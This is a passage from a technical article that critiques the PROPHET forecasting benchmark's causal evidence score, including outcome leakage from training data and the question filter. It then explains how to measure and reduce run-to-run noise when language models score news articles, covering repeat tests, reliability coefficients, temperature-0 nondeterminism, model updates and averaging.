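and the version for do(X = 0) has X = 0 on the right-hand side. An ordinary conditional probability would weight each case by how common it is when X happens. Forcing X cuts its link to its causes, so the formula weights each case by how common it is overall. Events from before the window drop out because no direct influence lasts longer than w days. Any chain of influence from an older event to the answer must pass through the window, where the case already accounts for it.

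Suppose the weak jobs report has one neighbour, the mass layoffs that several large employers announced in mid-January. Layoffs make a weak report more likely and also give the bank a separate reason to cut. The invented numbers below agree with the earlier ones for the bank, including the prior of 0.30.

| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of a cut if the report is weak | Probability of a cut if it is not |
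|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| No layoffs | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

If the report is forced to be weak, the probability of a cut is 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.41. If a weak report is prevented, the probability is 0.32 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.14 = 0.24. If the bank did cut, the article's CIL is the difference, 0.17.

Someone who only observes the report should use different weights. If layoffs precede 75% of weak reports but only 12% of the others, the probability of a cut is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.56 after a weak report and 0.18 otherwise. The difference is the contrast of 0.39 from the previous section, and more than half of it comes from the layoffs.

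Which of these two numbers results can depend on the length of the window. If the layoffs came three weeks before the report, a 30-day window includes them and gives 0.17, while a 3-day window excludes them, leaving nothing to adjust for, and gives 0.39. The revised paper says 30 days in the main text and 3 days in the appendix. The first version used 3 days, so the appendix may be out of date.

The revised formula also counts same-day events as neighbours, whereas the first version's proof used only earlier events. If a committee member comments on the jobs figures that afternoon, the comment is a consequence of the report, so holding it fixed would hide part of the report's effect on the decision.

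### Hidden causes and articles without an event

The formula can adjust only for events that appear in the collected articles. The committee's private views influence both what its members say in public and how they vote, but no article reports those views as an event. The derivation requires that there be no such hidden common causes, and neither of the two assumptions rules them out. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), which examines what-if forecasts from time-series models, recommends that any such system in use report the gap between association and causal effect, measured on its own data. PROPHET has no data for measuring this gap because nobody forced any of its events to happen.

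However, a perfect measure of causal effect would often be the wrong score for choosing answerable questions. Suppose a newspaper publishes a leaked draft of the bank's March announcement. The leak hardly affects the decision, so its true CIL is close to 0, even though the draft nearly settles the question. Similarly, an opinion poll can be strong evidence about an election without changing many votes. A benchmark that measured causal effects correctly might discard questions that articles like these answer.

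The formula would probably still give the leak a high score, because the committee's private decision is not among the neighbours and a model would give a cut a much higher probability with the leak than without it. The failure of the causal argument helps the benchmark here. It seems safer to read an estimated CIL as a difference in probability, adjusted for recent news, than as the effect of an event.

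CIL also needs an event that might not have happened, and many articles don't describe one. One of the paper's case studies is about whether Tim Walz would win the 2024 vice-presidential debate against J.D. Vance. The high-scoring article says that Walz struggled to counter Vance effectively, which is partly the writer's opinion. Preventing this "event" could mean that Walz debated better or that the writer judged the same debate more kindly, and only the first would change who won.

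Another case study is about whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would raise its assessment of the public's risk from mpox above "very low", which it did. The high-scoring article reports that only 23% of the at-risk population was fully vaccinated by January 2023, and the low-scoring one mentions a strain with a 10% fatality rate. Tao and colleagues present the pair as evidence that CIL measures support precisely. But a new lethal strain seems at least as good a reason to raise the assessment as an old vaccination figure, and many readers would probably rank the two articles the other way round.

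### How a model supplies the probabilities

The numbers in the formula come from two prompts. The first lists the neighbouring events that happened and those that did not, then the article's own event under the words "Most importantly", and then the forecasting question. The model lists and rates reasons for each answer, as in Halawi and colleagues' system, then outputs a number between 0 and 1.

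The second prompt has the model estimate how likely a case is, using "world knowledge and commonsense". It doesn't require the probabilities of the cases to add up to 1. If the model answered 0.40 for layoffs and 0.80 for no layoffs, the CIL in the example would rise from 0.17 to 0.21. Anyone reusing the method can fix this by dividing the probabilities by their total.

The number of cases doubles with each neighbouring article. If 560 articles were spread evenly over two years, a 30-day window would hold about 23 of them, giving more than eight million cases. Tao and colleagues therefore compress the neighbouring articles into fewer events before summing. Three events still give eight cases, and each case requires estimates of its own probability, the probability of the answer with X and the probability of the answer without X, for a total of 24 estimates per article.

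According to the appendix, the team asked GPT-4o-mini for each probability twice and averaged the replies, but the revised main text names QwQ-32B as the model. The team called a single model several times because different models had given "slightly different" scores in pilot tests. The paper does not report how much the scores differed between models or how much the two replies differed. The ± values in its results tables come from running the forecasting systems twice, so they do not measure how stable an article's CIL is.

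CIL is a difference between noisy estimates, so small errors in them can matter a lot. In the layoffs example, if each of the four probabilities of a cut had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error in the CIL would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is large for a score of 0.17.

### A model that already knows the answer

Neither prompt states the outcome, but the training data may have included it, depending on which model produced the scores. The GPT-4o-mini version in the appendix dates from July 2024, so its training data cannot include the results of January 2025. QwQ-32B came out in March 2025, so its training data could. Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on release dates because a model's stated training cutoff can be wrong by a few months.

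A memorized outcome could distort CIL in either direction. If a model has memorized that the bank cut rates, it may put the probability of a cut at 0.95 whether or not the jobs report was weak, and the CIL falls to 0. Or it may treat "the report was not weak" as describing a hypothetical world where the memorized outcome doesn't apply, and answer 0.50 for that case. The CIL is then 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and almost any article about something that really happened could get a similar score.

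Telling the model to ignore what it knows only partly helps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the others resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed the most on business questions (91%) and the least on politics and geopolitics (33%).

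The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek-V3.2 was no better than GPT-5.1. This makes memory a much more likely explanation than difficulty.

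Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model check confident, correct forecasts for statements of the outcome or later events described in the past tense. Such an audit can catch obvious leaks, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, the scores showed an advantage from memory even though more than 98% of the reasoning contained no visible reference to later events. The gap was larger for models trained specifically for reasoning (0.086) than for the rest (0.064). QwQ-32B is also a reasoning model.

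*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) concludes that prompts fail here because models can't reliably judge when they learned something. It proposes instead to split a forecast's rationale into separate claims, check when each claim could first have been known, and base the forecast only on claims that pass. For CIL, the simplest protection is to score the articles with a model released before the questions resolved. Current models were released too late for PROPHET's questions, so recomputing the scores with a better model today would mean using one that may have been trained on news from January 2025.

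### Which questions the filter keeps

In the revised version, a question enters the main set, called L1, if at least one of its articles has a CIL above 0.7. This rule put 612 questions in L1 and the other 43 in a second set, L2. The L1 questions have about 560 articles each, and the articles average 1,250 words.

The mean CIL is -0.013 even in L1, the set of questions that the benchmark classes as answerable, so the news there was almost evenly balanced on average. Articles with positive scores average 0.204 and those with negative scores average -0.250. If few articles score exactly 0, these averages imply that about 52% favour the correct answer and 48% oppose it.

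These averages also imply that a typical article changes the probability by more than 20 percentage points, which seems like a lot when each question has hundreds of articles. Some of this may be noise, since random errors move both the positive and the negative averages further from zero, even though they cancel in the overall mean.

Noise also makes it easier to pass a test that needs only one high score. Suppose that errors push one article in 200 above 0.7, independently of one another. A question with 560 articles would then have a 94% chance of entering L1 even if none of them offered real support. In fact, 93% of questions entered. The error rate here is invented, so this doesn't show that noise selected the questions, but the paper reports no spread in the scores that would rule it out. Scoring each question's top article again would take few calls and help check for this.

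Even a filter with no noise would remove questions with surprising outcomes. Suppose that on each of ten questions, all the news points the same way and justifies a probability of 80%. On average, eight turn out as the news suggested. A forecaster who says 80% on all ten then gets a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 100% does worse, with 0.20. If the filter drops the other two questions because no article supported what happened, the overconfident forecaster gets a perfect 0 and the careful one gets 0.04. The first version had a stricter rule that required enough high-scoring articles, and it sent 53 of its 152 questions to L2, so this problem may have been more serious there.

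Paleka and colleagues found a different flaw in the first version. At least 10% of its questions were trivial to forecast for anyone who knew when they had resolved. For example, the question "Will the bank cut its rate by the end of 2026?" can resolve early only if the bank has already cut. If it is among questions that resolved in January 2025, the answer must be yes. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The revised PROPHET still selects questions by the month in which they resolved, so it could have the same flaw. CIL does not prevent this, because a question can have strong supporting articles and still have an answer that can be inferred from its resolution date.

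### Whether the scores predict accuracy

To validate CIL, Tao and colleagues checked whether news improved forecasts more on L1 than on L2. Three models made forecasts without news, with ten articles chosen by similarity to the question, and with ten chosen by the relevance ratings of Halawi and colleagues' system. The results below are Brier scores, averaged over two runs, from the first version of the benchmark, which had 99 questions in L1 and 53 in L2.

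| Model and question set | No news | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, L1 | 0.254 | 0.212 | 0.200 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, L1 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, L1 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.198 |
| GPT-4o, L2 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.243 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, L2 | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, L2 | 0.208 | 0.233 | 0.261 |

News improved every model's forecasts on L1. On L2, similarity search slightly improved two models' forecasts and worsened the third's, and the relevance ratings worsened all three. Tao and colleagues conclude that CIL identifies answerable questions whichever model makes the forecast.

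Another possible explanation for the L2 results is that the news on some questions was informative but pointed to an outcome that didn't happen. The articles that the systems retrieved for L2 had a mean CIL of about -0.05, against roughly 0 to +0.02 for L1, so they leaned slightly towards the wrong answer. Such questions should be treated differently from unanswerable ones, which would leave a forecaster uncertain, because a fair test of forecasting should include some surprising outcomes.

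Models also made forecasts from the ten articles with the highest CIL. GPT-4o's Brier score on L1 fell to 0.160, from 0.212 with similarity search. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest score, 0.137, down from 0.242. With the prompt that GPT-4o used, the small model Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 0.266 to 0.249, but with a simpler prompt to think step by step, it improved from 0.348 to 0.233. Forecasts were better with high-CIL articles from the first 20% of a question's timeline than with similarity search over the whole timeline.

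These gains show that the scores contain information about direction, because ten articles picked at random would not have helped this much. They are weaker evidence that CIL measures support accurately, because a positive CIL already means that an article moves a model towards the answer known to be right, and the test then finds that such articles move models towards that answer. Someone who already knows the answer can usually find ten articles that point to it among hundreds. Tao and colleagues treat this selection as an upper bound on performance, not as a usable method.

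The scoring and the test also use similar methods. In the first version, the prompt that estimates P(answer | X = 1, case) and the forecasting prompt used in these comparisons share the same five instructions, including the advice to think like Nate Silver. If GPT-4o-mini gives too much weight to a dramatic headline under these instructions, GPT-4o may well do the same, and agreement between the models would then reflect a shared bias. Ratings from people who didn't know the outcomes would be a more independent test.

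Other researchers do not appear to have adopted CIL. Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), is easy to confuse with PROPHET but has no connection with CIL. It uses live questions, so no model can have learned the answers in training. However, *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that developers must wait days or weeks for events to resolve before they know whether a change to their system has helped.

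## Measuring how far repeated calls disagree

Tao and colleagues left out the spread between repeated replies, but measuring it takes only a few hundred calls. In a repeat test, the user scores the same articles several times under identical conditions and records how much the scores vary.

### Running a repeat test

The first step is to keep the prompt, temperature, length limit, model version and any reasoning-length setting the same across calls, so that only chance varies. The model version should be a dated one, because a provider can point a general name at a newer model.

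The sample of articles should cover the whole scale, from strong evidence for no to strong evidence for yes. A model might score football results 0 every time but give the same jobs report anything from +2 to +4, so a sample of mostly irrelevant articles would make its scores look more stable than they are. One way to cover the scale is to score a large pool of articles once and draw equal numbers from each part of the scale. The test should exclude those first scores, because a +5 on one call is often partly due to chance, and the article's later scores will tend to be lower.

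Each call needs a fresh conversation. If the user asks for five scores in one reply, the model generates the later scores from text that includes the earlier ones, so the scores will agree too closely. The user should also turn off any caching that returns a stored reply.

Five calls give only a rough idea of the noise on one article, because a standard deviation estimated from five scores is typically off by about a third. But five calls on each of 50 articles are enough to estimate the typical noise to within about 5%.

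The results should include invalid replies. If three calls return +3 and two return "none", the three scores are identical, but the calls disagree about whether the article is relevant. The results should also count refusals, cut-off replies and scores outside the scale. Repeating a failed call until it returns a number, without reporting the failures, hides these problems.

### The spread for one article

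Suppose five calls on the jobs article return 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2, with a mean of 2.6. The squared differences between each score and the mean add up to 3.2. Dividing this sum by 4 gives a variance of 0.80, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.89. The divisor is one less than the number of scores because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of an endless series of calls.

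The standard error describes how far the mean of five scores typically falls from the long-run average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of calls, here 0.89 / √5 = 0.40. The standard deviation describes how far a single score typically falls from that average, so making more calls reduces only the standard error. With five scores, a 95% confidence interval for the long-run average extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, here from 1.5 to 3.7.

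On the example prompt's two-deciban scale, a score of 2 means a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and a score of 4 means 6.3. Starting from a 30% chance of a cut, a user who made only one call could have ended up with a forecast of either 52% or 73%, depending on which score the model returned.

People also report the share of identical answers, but they calculate it in at least three ways. One is the share of calls that returned the most common score, which is 60% in the example. Another is the share of pairs of calls that match, which is 30% of the ten possible pairs. The strictest is the share of articles that get the same score on every call, and the five calls in the example do not all match. This last share falls as the number of calls grows. If each call had a 90% chance of returning an article's usual score, three calls would all return it for 73% of articles and five calls for 59%. *LLM Predictive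 Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports the second and third measures for the same data. A model read comments from 11,020 people and predicted, in three separate runs, how each person would rate their experience. Pairs of runs agreed on 87% of the ratings, and all three runs agreed on 80.9%.

### Reliability across a set of articles

A standard deviation of 0.89 is small if the articles' true scores run from -5 to +5, and large if they all lie between 0 and 1. The intraclass correlation compares the two kinds of variation:

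intraclass correlation = variance between articles / (variance between articles + variance between calls)

It is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from real differences between articles. Take four articles with five invented scores each:

| Article | Scores | Mean | Variance between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak jobs figures | 2, 3, 2, 4, 2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Jump in inflation | -3, -3, -2, -3, -4 | -3.0 | 0.50 |
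| Guide to the committee's vote | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Cautious speech by a member | 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The variance between calls averages 0.45. The four article means have a variance of 5.56, but 0.45 / 5 = 0.09 of that comes from variation between calls, so the variance between articles is 5.47. The intraclass correlation for a single call is 5.47 / (5.47 + 0.45) = 0.92. Li and colleagues also define a version for the mean of several raters, which is normally higher, so anyone who reports the statistic should state which version it is.

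Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 - observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two calls on the same article. The expected disagreement is the average difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 when calls always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. For plain labels, every mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the difference is usually squared. In the table, this gives an observed disagreement of 0.90, an expected disagreement of 9.53 and an alpha of 0.91. Alpha can also be calculated when scores are missing, which helps when some calls return "none". Researchers conventionally treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value.

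Both coefficients are above 0.9 here, although fewer than half of the pairs of calls match exactly. Alpha can also be low when most pairs match. Suppose a user scores 100 articles twice each. Ninety get 0 both times, and the other ten get 0 on one call and +3 on the other. The share of identical answers is 90%, but alpha is -0.05. No +3 was repeated, so a single +3 from this model is almost uninformative.

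When nearly every answer is 0, repeated calls will often give identical answers by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows that if one of two labels makes up 95% of the answers, two raters who answer at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time. News searches return many articles with little bearing on the question, so evidence scores are often mostly 0. A user should therefore also report how often the non-zero scores repeat.

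Coefficients such as the intraclass correlation depend on which articles are in the sample. Adding a few extreme articles raises them even if the model is as noisy as before, and a narrow sample lowers them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, from 50 scores for each of 58 chatbot replies, yet the typical standard deviation for one reply was 0.60 on a scale from 1 to 10. The replies were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 for the two sets, so there was little real variation between them and even modest noise lowered the correlations. For someone scoring one article, the standard deviation in points is more useful because it does not depend on the other articles.

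A repeat test also covers only one source of error. In a simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), reliability was 0.93 when only differences between runs counted as error, and 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted too. Stable scores can also disagree with people's scores, a problem that *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examines.

### What repeat tests have found

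Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight models judge every item three times with the same prompt and settings, at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, using SummaC, a collection of about 5,200 articles with summaries. In the other, they read two chatbots' conversations and picked the better one or declared a tie, using 761 items from MT-Bench.

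| Judge | Alpha, factual consistency | Alpha, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.80 on either task. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. Running more repeats did not noticeably change the results. This is expected, because alpha measures agreement between single calls, and extra calls only make the estimate more precise.

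Reliability also depended on what the judges rated. On a third benchmark, they scored summaries from 1 to 5 for four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored coherence and factual consistency reliably across repeated calls, but all three judges had low reliability on fluency. A user therefore can't assume that a model that is reliable on another rating task will also score evidence reliably.

The factual consistency task is probably the closest published equivalent to scoring news evidence, since many of its items are news stories and the judge must decide whether a text supports a statement. Scoring evidence leaves more room for disagreement, because the judge must decide what the article implies for an event that hasn't happened, not just what it states. On the other hand, Haldar and Hockenmaier's prompt may have added some noise. It lists "key points missing from the summary" as a kind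 of inconsistency, and almost any summary leaves something out, so a judge could reasonably label many items either consistent or inconsistent. No published repeat test appears to cover news articles scored as evidence for a forecast.

More recent commercial models look steadier, though the tests are small. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three models marked 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam from 0 to 10 in half-points, each marking every answer three times at temperature 0. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The standard deviation of a model's three marks for the same answer averaged 0.00, 0.25 and 0.39 points, respectively.

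Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro's marks for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16, as happens when two marks agree and the third is two points away. The prompt also included a model answer and the official marking rules. Someone scoring news has no model answer to supply, so the same models may do worse on evidence.

High repeatability can come from using only a few points on the scale, as with Gemma 3's long run of 3s. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored other models' replies for misalignment three times each at temperature 0. It gave 94% of the replies the same score each time, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. But when Akarajaradwong and colleagues had the same model mark the 15 exam answers, it gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5. A repeat test should therefore also count how often the model used each point.

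Coefficients estimated from small samples are uncertain. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each, and the scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.87, so the reliability of its scoring could be poor or good.

Some items are also much noisier than others, which an overall figure doesn't show. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the median question had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, compared with an average of about 14%. Eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20% for each judge. If evidence scores behave similarly, most articles need few repeats and a minority need many. In that case, the most useful summary is a list of the articles with the largest spreads, because they may share a feature that the prompt doesn't cover, such as strong facts on both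 sides.

### Why a steady average is not enough

In several repeat tests from 2026, a model's average score over a dataset hardly changed between runs, but many individual scores changed. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs for which an artist was nominated for an award. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each item on a list as correct or incorrect, and a formula turned these marks into a score from 0 to 1. The judge scored three models' answers five times at a temperature of 0.7, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017.

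For each model, between 86.3% and 89.9% of the answers got the same score all five times, so the scores of roughly 900 to 1,200 answers per model changed at least once. Scores at the bottom of the scale make the judge look more consistent here too. About 39% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0, often because they contained nothing that could match the correct list. If all of those zeros repeated, the scores of more than a fifth of its other answers changed.

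In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs for each task ten times on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the measure. The standard deviation for a single output was 0.043 to 0.054, equivalent to about half a point on a scale from -5 to +5.

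Averages are steady because the errors cancel. The noise in an average of 9,045 independent scores is about 1/95 of the noise in one score. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, any two runs gave different experience ratings to 13% of the texts, but the overall distribution of ratings shifted by only 0.5%, since about as many ratings went up as down.

Benchmark builders can rely on these disagreements cancelling out in the average when they rank models, but that doesn't help a forecaster with one jobs report. It also doesn't help someone filtering questions by a threshold, because the number that pass can stay nearly constant from run to run while the questions that pass change. The standard deviation per item is therefore the more useful measure for choosing a model to score single articles, since a stable dataset average is almost no evidence that individual scores are stable.

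### Why scores vary at temperature 0

Small rounding differences can change a score even at temperature 0. A language model adds up a very large number of terms for every token it produces, and the computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) - 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ - 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

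Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of additions varies mainly because providers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the software on the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the input, so the same request gets a different order of additions in a batch of 8 than in a batch of 32. The rounding errors then carry through the model's layers to the token probabilities. The common explanation, that the order varies at random because GPUs do many calculations at once, is incomplete. When a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

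These differences are tiny, so they change the score only when the top two scores are almost equally likely, for example when +2 has a probability of 45.01% and +3 has 44.99%. Consistent with this, *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts at temperature 0 varied on only 7 of 29 questions.

Rounding is more likely to change a score when the model reasons at length, because one changed word early on can lead to a different argument. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much models' accuracy varied when only the computing set-up changed. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the standard deviation of accuracy was 7 to 13 percentage points for a small model trained to reason at length, and 0 to 3 points for two models that were not. The contest has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy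 by more than 3 points, but the gap is still large. A prompt that asks for a few sentences of reasoning should produce an amount of variation somewhere between the two.

Setting a random seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws used in sampling but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Dalerci and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed for their ten runs, and the scores still varied. They note that OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs even with these settings.

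People who run a model on their own hardware can remove the variation by using software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies with ordinary software and only one with the modified version. The modified software is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, which also makes replies repeatable at temperatures above 0 if the user sets a seed. Users of a commercial service generally can't make this change. They should spread a repeat test at temperature 0 over different times of day, since calls sent in one burst may meet similar traffic and agree more than usual.

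Identical replies are useful for audits because someone else can reproduce the score exactly, but they do not make the score more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off for the factual consistency task, the judges' accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below that of an average single run with sampling. These differences are about as small as the ordinary variation between runs, so turning sampling off probably made little difference, although Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the result as a loss of performance. Fixed output also hides how close the decision was. If a model gives +3 a probability of 40%, +2 a probability of 35% and +4 the rest, it will return +3 on every call at temperature 0, and the user will not see that the other scores had a combined probability of 60%.

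### Model updates

All of these tests assume that the model stays the same. Over several weeks it may change, because providers update models, change the numerical precision they run them at, and alter the software around them, often without telling users.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent short requests to 189 commercial model services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply, which reveal small changes that the text would not. They flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which should exclude ordinary noise. They conclude that undisclosed changes are "pervasive", for open-weight models as well as closed ones. Confirming each change would require the providers' own records,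 and a detectable shift in probabilities may not move an evidence score much.

Without repeated calls, people can mistake random variation for a model update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the code it wrote for the same task the next day failed a test. The paper suggests that the service changed without notice, but two calls to an unchanged model could differ in the same way.

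A model update can do more harm than call noise because it can move every later score in the same direction. Suppose a user follows the March rate decision from January, and an update in February raises the model's scores by half a point on average, which is one deciban on the example scale. If the user then adds up the scores of ten independent articles, the update alone multiplies the odds of a cut by 10. Repeating each call would not reveal the shift, since the new scores would agree with one another.

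The best protection is to rescore a fixed set of articles at intervals. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends building such an audit set from items with known properties and rescoring it after any change of provider, version or settings. For long projects, it also suggests scheduled checks, for example every quarter. Someone who updates a forecast each week would need to check more often, at least before each important batch of scores. Storing the date and model version with every score lets the user identify later which scores a change affected.

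*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a standard test from software monitoring to compare the whole distribution of results before and after a date. This is sensible when the items differ between dates. With a fixed audit set, comparing each article with itself is better, because an update could raise some scores and lower others without changing the distribution. This comparison also measures the overall shift. With 50 articles, five calls each on both dates and a standard deviation of 0.9 between calls, the standard error of the average change is 0.08 points, so an average shift of half a point would be obvious.

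## Averaging calls and deciding how many to make

The five calls on the jobs article returned scores of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2, with a variance of 0.80. A user who wants a steadier number can make more calls and average the scores. But every call costs money, and some errors remain no matter how many calls are averaged.

### How fast the noise falls

Suppose each call returns the model's long-run average for the article plus a random error with variance σ², and the error in one call says nothing about the error in the next. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of R scores has variance Rσ². Averaging divides the sum by R, which divides its variance by R²:

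variance of the average = Rσ² / R² = σ² / R

The standard error is the square root of this, σ/√R. For the jobs article it is 0.89 with one call, 0.40 with five, 0.28 with ten and 0.20 with twenty. Going from one call to five reduces it by 0.49 points, but going from five to twenty reduces it by only 0.20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls.

The derivation fails if the errors are correlated. If the errors of any two calls have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ² × (ρ + (1 - ρ)/R), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.2, the variance for the jobs article would stay above 0.16 even after a thousand calls, while five independent calls would bring it down to 0.16. This is another reason to start a fresh conversation for each call.

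Averaging also makes scores more reliable across a set of articles. Averaging R calls divides the call variance in the intraclass correlation by R and leaves the variance between articles alone. If r is the intraclass correlation for one call, the result is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much a longer test would improve on a shorter one:

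reliability of the average = R × r / (1 + (R - 1) × r)

If one call has a reliability of 0.50, five calls have 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.

| Reliability of one call | 2 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Solving for R gives the number of calls needed to reach a target: target × (1 - r) / (r × (1 - target)). In Haldar and Hockenmaier's factual consistency task, Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.33. A user who treats that alpha as r and codes the labels as 0 and 1 would have to average nine calls to reach a target of 0.80. Qwen3, with an alpha of 0.79, would need two.

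### Mean, median or trimmed mean

Two alternatives to the mean are the median, which is the middle score, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The trimmed means below drop one score from each end.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed: 2, 3, 2, 4, 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| One stray score: 3, 3, 2, 3, -4 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.7 |
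| Two peaks: 3, 3, -3, 3, -3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.0 |

When the scores are skewed, the three methods don't converge as you make more calls. If the model returns +2 on 60% of calls and a higher score on the rest, the median settles at +2 and the mean above it. The mean is usually better here because the higher scores carry information. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* illustrates this with four invented journal articles that an expert scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. A model scores each article five times and mostly answers 3, so all four have a median of 3. Their means are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, which matches the expert's order.

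When the errors follow a bell curve, the median also needs more calls than the mean to reach the same precision. With five calls, the median has about 43% more variance than the mean, and the trimmed mean has about 14% more.

Stray scores affect the median and the trimmed mean less than the mean. A -4 among 3s probably comes from a reversed sign or from software that picked the wrong number out of the reply. That reply is still worth reading, because if one call in five reverses the sign, the prompt has a fault that trimming would hide. A sensible default is to use the mean, also calculate the median, and check any article where the two differ by more than a point.

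None of the three methods summarizes a distribution of scores with two peaks well. Suppose the model returns +3 on half of all calls and -3 on the other half. The mean of many calls is close to 0, a score the model never gives. The median of five calls is always +3 or -3, and its standard deviation is 3, the same as for a single call. The mean of five calls has a standard deviation of 1.3. If the model returned +3 on 70% of calls, the median of five would still be -3 about one time in six.

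Two peaks usually mean that the calls are answering different questions, and reading one reply from each peak should show what those questions are. The article may contain strong facts on both sides, such as weak jobs figures and a jump in inflation, with each call focusing on one of them. The mean is then a fair net score, but the user should record that the article is mixed. Or the prompt may be ambiguous. If it doesn't specify whether a cut at an emergency meeting in early March counts as yes, an article about emergency talks could get +3 under one reading and -3 under the other. The user should then rewrite the prompt, since more calls would only measure the split more precisely.

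### What repeating one prompt leaves behind

Averaging brings the score closer to the model's long-run average for one particular prompt. A different wording with the same meaning can have a different long-run average, and this wording effect is the same in every call that uses the prompt. If W wordings each get R calls, the variance of the overall average is

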